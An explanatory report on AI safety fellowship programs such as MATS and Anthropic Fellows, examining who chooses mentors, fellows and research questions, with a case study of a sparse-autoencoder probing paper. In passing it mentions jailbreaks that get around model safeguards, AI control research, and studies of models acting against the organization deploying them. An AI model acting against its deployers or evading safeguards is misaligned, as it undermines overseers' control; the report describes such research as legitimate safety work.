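# Alignment research from fellowship programs since 2024, and who sets its agenda

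## What the programs are and what is disputed about them

In an AI safety research fellowship, a newcomer to the field does a short, usually paid research project under someone established in it. AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the branch concerned with getting those systems to pursue what their makers intend. The fellowships started as training but have also become a sizeable source of research. MATS, which runs the best-known program, reports more than 215 publications over four years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and reports that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

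Fellows mostly work on problems that a more senior person suggested. Many of those senior people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It is therefore unclear whether the programs are moving the choice of research questions out of the labs or supplying the labs with additional labor.

### What a fellow does

Entry requirements are light, but places are competitive. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, any adult may apply, with or without experience in AI safety. LASR Labs, a London program, has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who had never worked on AI safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) told engineering students that the main technical requirement for Anthropic's fellowship is strong Python programming. MATS's *How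 has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 per place. The commentary on that page misdescribes its table of applicants' education, so the count deserves a little caution. LASR calls the people it admits participants, SPAR calls them mentees, and MATS used to call them scholars. This report calls them all fellows.

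A mentor is the established researcher who supervises the project, often while holding a job elsewhere. Mentors suggest or approve the question, comment on results and help fellows find professional opportunities. The fellow writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. MATS asks mentors for at least an hour a week, and one biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offers two half-hour meetings and says they will not debug code. Because mentors often had only one or two hours a week, MATS built up a support staff, and its research managers now meet most fellows weekly to discuss strategy and help with stalled projects.

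A MATS fellow typically spends the early weeks settling on a research question with their mentor, then writes a research plan and presents a poster at a closing symposium. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS estimates that extensions account for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Most fellows therefore stay for closer to a year than the advertised ten or twelve weeks.

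Pay varies a good deal among the programs. MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month plus housing and meals for the cohort that starts in January 2027, and up to $16,000 a month for rented computing power. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its mid-2026 cohorts, about two and a half times the MATS stipend, and about $15,000 a month for computing power. LASR pays £15,000 for thirteen weeks.

Nearly all of this effort goes toward a paper. Fellows without a record in the field need one quickly, and LASR promises "a published result and evidence that you can do research." Mentors also benefit, and SPAR's page for them invites experts to work with promising talent "to advance your research agenda." A lab can let outsiders publish at little risk if their work doesn't involve its secrets, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces. But a question that takes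 three years, or that needs access to a lab's unreleased systems, fits badly into a three-month project, and this probably narrows the range of topics before anybody has proposed one.

### From one mentor to hundreds of fellows

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it under the name "ML Alignment Theory Scholars," with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. In the final phase, each participant took an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it. Hubinger picked the pieces, and participants signed up for the ones they liked. Later programs repeated this arrangement on a larger scale, with senior researchers proposing topics and newcomers choosing among them.

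The first full cohort followed in 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The mentors came from OpenAI and smaller organizations such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both nonprofits that work on the theory of alignment. MATS has written that from then on it aimed to "parallelize" the field as far as the supply of mentors and talent prudently allowed. By the winter of 2023–24, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, was the dominant topic, featuring in 52% of fellows' presentations, according to a MATS retrospective. The retrospective also reported that mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team. Because mentors were evaluating their own fellows, these figures are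 better evidence of the program's aims than of its results. There is firmer evidence from the extension that ran from April to July 2024, in which 75% of 36 fellows published something, though MATS counted forum posts and code as well as papers.

Other programs were starting up at the time. LASR Labs had five groups in 2023 and produced five papers in 2024, all accepted by workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, to match students around the world with advisors. In November 2024, forum user agucova (2024) announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* that Kairos, a new organization for building up the field, would take over SPAR. Around the same time, Anthropic opened applications for a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 fellows. It had completed about a dozen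 projects with outside collaborators in the preceding year.

The programs have grown quickly since then. MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* page, written in advance, lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) also added its first autumn cohort, bringing it to three fellowships a year. SPAR (2025) expected just over 200 fellows in its autumn round, and Kairos (2026) expects "well over 500" in SPAR's latest round, which received 6,000 applications.

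| Program | Format | Length | Latest cohort size | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Full-time, mostly in person in Berkeley or London | 10–12 weeks, then an optional 6–12 months | 120 fellows planned for summer 2026 | MATS, an independent nonprofit |
| Anthropic Fellows | Full-time, with shared workspaces in Berkeley and London | 4 months | Only a total: over 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic, a frontier lab |
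| LASR Labs | Full-time, in person in London, in teams of 3–4 | 13 weeks | Roughly 15–20 (estimate from the five papers of 2024) | LASR Labs |
| SPAR | Part-time and remote, 5–20 hours a week | 3 months | Well over 500 expected in the latest 2026 round | Kairos, a nonprofit |

SPAR's headcount overstates how much work its fellows do, because they work part-time. If they average 12.5 hours a week, the midpoint of the range SPAR gives, 500 fellows work about as many hours as 156 full-time people.

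LASR Labs lists MATS, PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA as similar programs. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley is also similar. OpenAI (2026) has announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, scheduled for September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows will work with OpenAI mentors toward a paper, benchmark or dataset, without access to the company's internal systems. Google DeepMind researchers mentor at MATS, LASR and SPAR.

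### Four ways to set an agenda

Agenda-setting means deciding which research questions get worked on. There are four ways to do this in a fellowship, and different people may control each one.

The most visible way to set the agenda is to propose the research problem. Who does this varies widely, even within the autumn 2026 MATS cohort. A MATS stream is one mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. In the large stream that Anthropic's researchers lead, staff pitch projects, and fellows choose one or pitch their own. A biosecurity mentor gives the fellow wide latitude, as long as they agree that the project is useful and viable.

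Programs choose their mentors earlier, and that choice attracts less notice. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS and 57 mentors took part. The rejected applicants presumably had research agendas too, but those agendas were not on the list that fellows saw.

Funders influence the field mostly through their power to refuse money, and they can do this without suggesting any research questions. A program that cannot pay its fellows closes, and its mentors' questions are then dropped or left until someone else takes them up. Funders can also be more directly involved, as the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) was when it helped shape Kairos's plans.

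In one call for applicants, Anthropic listed interest in a full-time role at the company as one sign of a good fit. A fellow who hopes for such a job has a reason to pick a project that the company's researchers will care about, even if nobody tells them to.

Several parties can set the agenda for a single paper. An OpenAI employee might propose the problem, a nonprofit's staff might have picked that employee as a mentor, a foundation might pay the stipend, and Anthropic might hire the author.

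### Three readings

One reading, which can be called the widening reading, is that the programs increase the number of people and institutions that decide what safety researchers study. Newcomers no longer need a job at a lab or a suitable PhD place to work on the problem with expert help. They also have a broad choice of topics and mentors. In 2026, MATS fellows could work on the philosophical conditions for trusting an AI system, on ARC's mathematical explanations of neural networks, or on models of pandemic defenses. SPAR's mentors for spring 2026 included people from RAND, MIRI, the American Enterprise Institute and several universities. The strongest support for this reading comes from the new organizations, because they go on choosing research questions for years. MATS counts more than 30 initiatives that its alumni co-founded, including Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models from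 outside the labs. MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS."

However, fellows may not spread evenly across the broad range of options that programs offer. "Parallelizing" a field also doesn't necessarily diversify it, since a hundred people can work at the same time on variations of one idea.

Those who see the programs as outsourcing take the labs' own descriptions at face value. Anthropic offers funding and mentorship to people who will investigate some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions." When it launched the program, it wrote that outside collaborations "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities." Anthropic does not formally employ the fellows, but it uses their work. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's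 safeguards) from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic describes the result as a key component of the protections on its more capable models. The pattern extends beyond Anthropic's own program. Anthropic ran a session where its researchers and others from OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research pitched projects for MATS's summer 2026 "megastream," which had been renamed the "Anthropic Stream" by autumn.

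This kind of influence does not require a lab employee to take part. One of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026, from UC Berkeley, aims to detect the behaviors described in Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, in which models act against the organization deploying them. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two internal safety teams. The timing does not establish a motive, but replacing in-house safety staff with outside fellows would fit this reading well.

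There are objections to the outsourcing reading. Anthropic also cited the need for "a diversity of perspectives" in its launch announcement, and a researcher on a lab's payroll may well pitch a question that management never asked for. The outsourcing reading is also easy to confuse with a separate worry, which a commenter raised with Kairos, that people who train in these programs will end up helping AI companies move faster. That could happen even if every fellow chose their topic freely.

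On the network reading, a fairly small set of funders and senior researchers matters more than the line between labs and outsiders. These people move between the two sides and largely agree on what is worth doing. The careers of MATS alumni give this reading some support. One fellow from summer 2023 worked under Hubinger, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and went on to mentor fellows at SPAR and MATS. Another, according to MATS, is now a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the field. SPAR looks for mentors with the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so graduates of one program can become supervisors in another. Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and thanked it for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans." Kairos is also building a shared database of program participants and job applicants,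 which it hopes organizations across the field will use to find people.

Whether employers set the agenda depends largely on whether researchers' views about what matters come from their employer or stay with them when they change jobs. If Hubinger would propose the same projects at a nonprofit as at a lab, his employer explains little about his choice of projects. A connected group of researchers might then be setting the agenda, but people in small fields tend to know each other, and that is poor evidence that they control it jointly.

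### Four questions for every case

To tell which reading fits a particular case, it helps to ask who chose the mentors, who proposed the problems, who paid, and who used the results. Hiring is not on this list because it affects a person's career more than it affects any one project, and it appears in employment records.

If the widening reading is right, we would expect program staff to choose mentors from many institutions, fellows or mentors outside the labs to propose a fair share of the problems, and funders to have no stake in a lab's plans. Labs might use the results, but they would often be responding to findings they had not asked for.

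If the outsourcing reading is right, labs would select the mentors, in practice from their own staff, and the problems would match priorities the labs had already stated. The lab would pay for the work, or a philanthropist would pay for work the lab wanted done anyway. The results would go into the lab's models, safeguards or research program.

If the network reading is right, the answers should be much the same whichever organization's name is on the program. Former fellows and their mentors would choose the next mentors, senior researchers would take their research problems with them when they changed employers, the same few funders would support several programs, and both labs and nonprofits would use the output.

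Some of the four answers are stronger evidence than others. Use by a lab settles little by itself, because it is compatible with all three readings. The origin of the problem is stronger evidence, especially its date. If a fellow or an outside mentor took up a question before any lab had named it as a priority, that counts against the outsourcing reading, even if every lab adopts the question a year later. The network reading needs a separate test, because almost any set of names can be made to look like a network. A line of work that won mentors and money despite objections from the field's leading funders and senior researchers would be good evidence against that reading.

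## How MATS chooses mentors, fellows and projects

Filan and Kidd, writing for MATS in *MATS mentor selection*, called its selection procedure a "chain of trust." MATS staff choose advisors, the advisors choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. Staff keep some oversight at every step. Filan and Kidd wrote that MATS works this way because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety and need to rely on the judgment of people who are.

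### From 87 applicants to 38 mentors

For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors. They wanted about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to admit 80, so most of the supervision they offered would go unused even if every mentor applicant was good.

Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, then chose about 30 to invite, and 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, the labs' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. For each applicant they reviewed, advisors could give an overall rating from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and state their confidence and any conflict of interest. Most advisors concentrated on applicants in their own area, and the median applicant had four reviews.

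MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because staff thought the advisors might share some biases. For neglected research areas, staff paid special attention to the advisors who specialized in them. MATS also accepted one person who expressed interest after it had expected to finish, because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and the cohort ended up with 77.

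Average scores between 5 and 7 matter a lot for agenda-setting. Suppose a specialist gives someone with an unusual research program a 9, and three other advisors give them a 4. The average is 5.25, well below the usual cutoff. That person gets in only if the staff decide the cohort needs them, but the staff set up the advisory system because they lacked the expertise to judge the whole field.

Success rates also differed by subject. MATS sorted mentors into five tracks. Oversight and control covers ways to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and to limit the damage if a model works against its developers. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or behavior. The "AI agency" track is mostly theory about how goal-directed systems behave and interact.

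| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 61% | 24 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 57% | 17 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 29% | 18 (23%) | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 8 (10%) | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 10 (13%) | 1.7 |

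The acceptance rates and the last column come from dividing the published counts. The counts add up to 86 applicants rather than 87. The rates assume that every accepted mentor was among those applicants.

Mentor applicants in oversight and control were about twice as likely to get in as those in interpretability. The advisors' own specialties probably don't explain the gap, since six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability and six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The advisors may have thought interpretability already had enough people, as it had featured in about half of fellows' presentations a year earlier. Or the popular subject may have attracted more weak applicants. It is hard to tell, because Filan and Kidd did not break the ratings down by track. Luck could also have played a part. If MATS had picked 38 of the 86 applicants at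 random, it would have chosen seven or fewer interpretability mentors about one time in 15.

Whatever the cause, mentor selection changed what fellows could work on. If MATS had accepted mentors at the same rate in every track, the cohort would have had about 11 in interpretability and eight in oversight and control. It actually had seven and 11, respectively. This shift could grow over several cohorts, since some fellows later mentor others in the subject they learned.

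A research area's share of fellows can differ from its share of mentors because some mentors take more fellows than others. Interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the fellows, while governance had 16% of the mentors and 10% of the fellows. In a hypothetical program, four mentors work at labs and take three fellows each, and six work elsewhere and take one each. The labs employ 40% of the mentors, but those mentors supervise 12 of the 18 fellows, or 67%.

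The share of mentors is a rough guide to how many research agendas a program offers, but the share of fellows better indicates how much work each agenda receives. MATS influences both. It set the number of fellows per mentor using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from its research managers and from fellows. An agenda can therefore receive a smaller share of the work even if MATS accepts every mentor who works on it.

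### Can outsiders check the advisors?

MATS at first kept the advisors' names private and published only how many worked in each field. A commenter on Filan and Kidd's post objected that these figures were almost useless to outsiders, because knowing that an advisor had worked at a lab or was interested in AI control did not help them decide whether to trust that advisor's judgment. The commenter preferred a list of names, which would also let the public hold the advisors accountable.

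MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity, and that they might be less honest if they feared reprisals. It compared the system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where the integrity of the process depends on the editors, in this case MATS's staff and its primary funders. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention without a great record, and suggested letting advisors decide for themselves whether to go public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, already gave that choice to the people who recommend its grants.

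MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, and the other two asked not to be named. The list did not include employers, but Ethan Perez works at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave is from FAR AI, all research organizations outside the labs. The other five named advisors were Alex Lawsen, Lawrence Chan, Lee Sharkey, Lewis Hammond and Michael Aird. All ten advised again for summer 2025, when MATS added Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas.

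There is no sign here that lab employees controlled the choice of mentors, but the ten people named do seem to come from a fairly small circle. At least four of them (Perez, Nanda, Shlegeris and Hobbhahn) have also supervised MATS fellows or pitched projects to them. MATS lists Shlegeris as a board member, along with the AI program director of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker. It also lists Hobbhahn's organization among those its alumni founded. This fits the network reading better than the outsourcing reading, although a small field would have some overlap anyway.

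The commenter's objection still partly holds. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, but it relied on advisors to flag the many less obvious conflicts, such as rating a close collaborator or a former fellow. Because the individual ratings remain private, a rejected applicant cannot find out whether four specialists disliked the proposal or one generalist did.

### The central evaluation

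Mentors used to choose their fellows largely without a common process. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, from 2025, said that the process was "not standardized between streams" and that each mentor would judge applicants mainly on their application to that mentor's stream. MATS centralized part of the review for the early 2026 cohort. For summer 2026 it went further and decided centrally which applicants to show to most of the mentors.

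Much of the detail comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to draw on MATS's own records. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. A language model then scored the rest against a rubric, and about 600 went on to the streams. Each stream ranked its applicants, and the top-ranked got offers.

For the empirical track, the largest, where fellows run experiments on AI models, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a part of the same analysis, gives the scoring formula:

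Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The research score also depends on how well applicants' experience matches the streams they applied to, which favors people who already work on something close to what the mentors do. The score keeps its full value for a direct match, but drops by 15% for adjacent experience and 40% for distant experience. An applicant with distant experience and otherwise top marks would lose a fifth of their total score.

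Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite, which may be too little for interpretability. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, another part of the analysis, examines which skills were associated with being ranked by a stream. With other scores held constant, applicants who were one standard deviation stronger in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. Mathematics made little difference for streams on control and oversight or on dangerous capabilities. The composite may therefore have screened out some mathematicians whom interpretability mentors would have liked, although the data cover only applicants who passed that screen. The numbers are more reliable than the commentary on them, which describes control streams as weighting mathematics strongly negatively, although the table shows a small positive effect.

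The same data give a rough idea of the subjects on offer in summer 2026. Of the 34 empirical streams in the analysis, 13 worked on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capability evaluations and eight on interpretability, with one stream counted twice. These subjects ranked in the same order among the mentors MATS accepted for winter 2024–25. The count excludes Nanda's large interpretability stream, which selects fellows separately.

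Empirical applicants whom mentors ranked tended to have higher composites. If you picked at random one applicant whom some stream had ranked and one whom no stream had ranked, the ranked one would have the higher composite 82% of the time. This figure is inflated, because most people who failed the central evaluation never reached a mentor. Among those who did, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. The composite also missed some promising people. Streams ranked five of the 14 applicants who advanced by a special route because of their results on CodeSignal, a coding test, but none of the 14 with the lowest composites among those who advanced in the regular way.

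In three cohorts, results on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who would get into MATS but had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, including the partly centralized one. There were no ratings yet for summer 2026 because the program had not finished. So there isn't much evidence that central review picks better fellows, though it could still pick different ones.

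According to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, MATS also scored how applicants prioritized the risks from AI. The analysis calls this an alignment score, which suggests that MATS compared their priorities with a preferred ranking, presumably its own. The score was not part of the composite, but the analysis recommends that MATS keep using it as a cheap and effective screen. MATS aims to reduce catastrophic risk, so it has good reason to ask whether applicants care about that. But people who think the field has its priorities wrong might score badly for that reason, and they are among the most important people to admit if the program is to widen the field's range of views.

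The other is a test of research taste, meaning a sense of which research is worth doing. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. About 394 people took it in summer 2026, when it was optional for each stream. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS made research taste one of the standardized assessments that empirical applicants take before applying to any stream. A mentor with unusual views about good research now has to choose from people who did well by a common standard.

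References may have a similar effect. The analysis found that a reference from an AI safety organization was a stronger signal of selection than any other type, and recommended pointing out such references to the streams. Applicants who already know someone in the field would benefit.

The megastream, the joint stream of Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, used its own test. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the megastream reviewed all of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who had passed the central evaluation, and sent some of them a five-hour engineering task designed by Anthropic. The scores of the 87 people who completed it had almost no correlation with MATS's composite (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). Everyone who took the test had already passed several filters, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, MATS decided who reached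 this stream, and the labs chose among them by a quite different standard.

### Who picks the project

Once the program starts, how much choice fellows have over their projects depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, Anthropic runs a session for the summer 2026 megastream where dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. They begin their assigned projects in the second week. The person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker at key milestones.

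MATS does not explain how this rule applies when fellows propose their own projects, but a fellow would presumably need to find a senior researcher willing to adopt the idea.

The topics on offer match the mentors' regular work fairly closely. They include AI control, resistance to jailbreaks, the welfare of AI models, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Perez leads an Anthropic team that works on control and robustness, and Kyle Fish, another mentor, leads the company's work on model welfare. This fits the outsourcing reading, though at least one mentor may have brought his topic with him to Anthropic. Fabien Roger, who now mentors on control, previously worked at Redwood, which specializes in it.

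The cybersecurity stream, where the mentors assign the direction, offered less choice. It came from Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks. MATS says the scope is narrow because the benchmarks depend on the company's non-public data on real incidents.

ARC's fellows work within its research program, the mathematical explanation of neural networks. MATS says the mentor and fellow discuss possible projects and choose one that suits both ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects during their stay, and some work with more than one mentor. Fellows have a real say in which projects they take on, but someone who doubts that ARC's approach can work would have little reason to apply.

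Fellows had the most freedom to choose their topic in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and when people can justifiably trust them. The mentor planned to discuss the state of his own research and the fellows' interests, and to agree on a topic with them by the second week. This freedom comes with a demanding entry standard, since the stream looks for people who are good at both philosophy and mathematics.

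These cases suggest that a fellow's freedom and a lab's influence are separate matters. The cybersecurity stream had no frontier lab behind it, yet its fellows had less choice of topic than those in the megastream, who could choose among dozens of projects. Choosing a project from a long list is still different from devising one, however, and a lab doesn't gain control of the agenda when a mentor from outside the labs assigns a topic.

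Other streams fall in between. For autumn 2026, MATS lists a Redwood stream that assigns projects by default but is open to pitches. One Google DeepMind mentor offers about five projects and will consider a fellow's own idea if it fits his or her interests. Roland S. Zimmermann's Google DeepMind stream is stricter, and fellows are told not to expect to work on their own research idea.

The megastream has also become more clearly a lab stream. MATS's page for the successor stream, *Anthropic*, still includes the pitch session but no longer includes the sentence about researchers from Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere, and all 11 mentors work at Anthropic. The change may be partly administrative, since Redwood had a separate stream by autumn, but fellows who apply to this stream now choose mainly among Anthropic researchers' ideas.

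### How many mentors work at labs

MATS gives a total of 100 mentors for summer 2026 but does not break it down by employer, and its stream pages do not provide enough information to count all of them by employer. Of the 13 mentors named for the megastream, 11 worked at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, based on the employer listed beside each name and ignoring university posts from which people are on leave.

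Including Nanda, who also had a stream that summer, at least 14 of the 100 mentors were at the three labs. MATS also lists Roger Grosse of Anthropic as the mentor of a separate stream but doesn't give a cohort, so the minimum could be 15. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because this count leaves out other Google DeepMind researchers who mentor at MATS. Neither the 14% nor the megastream's 100% is a reliable estimate of the labs' share of mentors across the program.

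Even the megastream's list of 13 named mentors doesn't include everyone who proposed projects. MATS gives "Ethan, Buck S, Evan" as examples of people who pitch a project and become its primary mentor. Ethan is clearly Perez, and the other two are presumably Shlegeris and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, neither of whom is on the list. Dozens of people pitch, so the list leaves out researchers both inside and outside the labs.

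The difference between mentors and fellows matters here as well, but this time the share of mentors may overstate the share of fellows. The selection analysis marks only six of the 87 people who took the megastream's test as receiving offers. If those six were all of the stream's fellows, 13% of MATS's mentors shared 5% of its fellows. But the megastream may have found other fellows in ways that the table does not cover, since some MATS applicants were also under consideration for Anthropic's own fellowship. The count of six is therefore too uncertain to show how much of MATS's labor goes to lab projects.

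Counting mentors by employer also puts everyone outside the labs into one group, which hides differences that matter to the network reading. At least three of the mentors MATS has listed more recently work at Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS. They would count as evidence of independence from the labs, but hardly from the field's main funders.

### What the publication totals measure

MATS has published running totals of its research output in its calls for applicants. The earliest figures below come from *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the call for the early 2026 cohort, and the next come from the call for summer 2026. MATS gave newer totals in an announcement on the mailing list DMANET (2026) and updated them again after closing applications for the January 2027 cohort.

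| Date | Publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for the cohort of early 2026 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| Call with a deadline of January 18, 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| June 3, 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | Not given |
| After September 6, 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each, so the citations don't all come from one or two famous papers. Between the January and September figures, publications rose by about 43% and citations by about 130%, which suggests that many of the new citations went to older papers. However, the first figure is for preprints and later ones are for "papers" or "research publications," so some of the growth in publications might come from counting more kinds of work.

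The totals show that other researchers read what fellows write, but they show little about who had the ideas. A paper counts the same whether the fellow came up with the question, picked it at Anthropic's pitch session or was assigned it by a mentor. MATS counts work that fellows coauthored, and the coauthors often include the mentor who proposed the project.

Citations are even harder to interpret. A program could get many citations by working on questions that several labs already care about, or by persuading labs to take up new ones. A stream with few citations might be working on a question that nobody needs answered, or on one that other people have yet to notice. A list of the projects pitched each summer, showing who proposed each one and what paper came out of it, would be much better evidence.

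## Neel Nanda's interpretability stream at MATS

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has worked with about 60 fellows through MATS, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its learned weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. Nanda runs a lab team and a fellowship stream on the same subject, and the team publicly changed direction in 2025, so the dates of the fellows' papers offer a way to check who had the ideas. If the fellows were just carrying out the team's plans, their papers on the new topics should have come after the change.

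### How Nanda selects fellows

Nanda's selection process is separate from the rest of MATS and consists mostly of doing research. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* describes the process for the cohort that started in January 2026. Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He planned to admit about 32 of them to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. The sprint would largely decide which eight or so continued to the 12-week program in Berkeley.

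In winter 2023–24, MATS already used a month of remote training and a sprint to decide which of Nanda's fellows to accept. The summer 2026 round again had room for about 32 people in the exploration phase. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) scheduled that phase for February and early March, months before the main program.

The process is demanding, but it gives newcomers a chance that a review of credentials might not. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience in mechanistic interpretability. In its central evaluation, by contrast, MATS marks applicants down when their experience is far from a stream's subject.

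People who don't make the final eight often stay in the field. In the summer 2025 round, five found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten more turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now leads DeepMind's applied interpretability team under Nanda, has his own MATS stream. According to MATS, he interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't end up working with.

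### How much fellows choose

Applicants pick their own problem, but Nanda gives them a long list of suggestions. He wrote that he would consider any application that showed strong research skill but "will be more excited about those matching my research interests." He also said he loved being surprised by something new.

In the same call, he said he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering neural networks. He preferred "model biology," the study of a model's high-level properties, and applied work that uses interpretability to do something useful. People who wanted to reverse-engineer a whole network could still apply, but they would start at a disadvantage.

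Fellows who reach the final phase work in pairs, and each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, with some support over Slack. Four pairs would have six hours of meetings a week in total, while eight full-time fellows put in about 320 hours, so he can't be directing most of what they do.

But the agenda depends on a few quick decisions. Nanda said his main role was "to lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own." His first examples were choosing a good problem and knowing when to leave a dead end, skills he noted take a long time to learn but very little time to use. A fellow can run every experiment independently on a question that Nanda steered them toward in one meeting.

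### A negative result on sparse autoencoders

The first paper concerns a technique that much of the field, including Nanda's team, had invested in heavily. A model's activations mix many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, will match a concept that people can understand. In a common version, training tries to minimize:

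Loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to use fewer latents. Researchers often compared SAE designs by how well they managed this trade-off, but an SAE can score better on that measure without becoming more useful.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations. If SAEs pick out meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few SAE latents should do well when an ordinary probe is hard to train. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did the work in Nanda's stream, as they wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

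The fellows collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels in one marked whether a news headline had run on the front page, and those in another marked whether the second half of a text followed logically from the first. The fellows worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a set that DeepMind's team had released. They repeated the core experiments on a smaller Gemma model and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

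For each dataset, they found the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, usually taking the top 16 or 128, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression. The comparison imitated what a practitioner would do:

1. Train the standard methods, choose the best on validation data, and measure it on test data.
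2. Add the SAE probes to the options, choose again, and measure the new choice on the same test data.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second to get the benefit of having SAEs available.

The fellows scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They expected SAE probes to underperform when data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. But SAE probes gave no advantage in the difficult conditions either.

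In one experiment, much of the SAE probes' apparent benefit came from giving them more information than the methods they were compared with. When the probes could use every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, their win rate against methods that used only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The fellows then built a stronger conventional method that also used the whole text, and the rate dropped to 8.7%.

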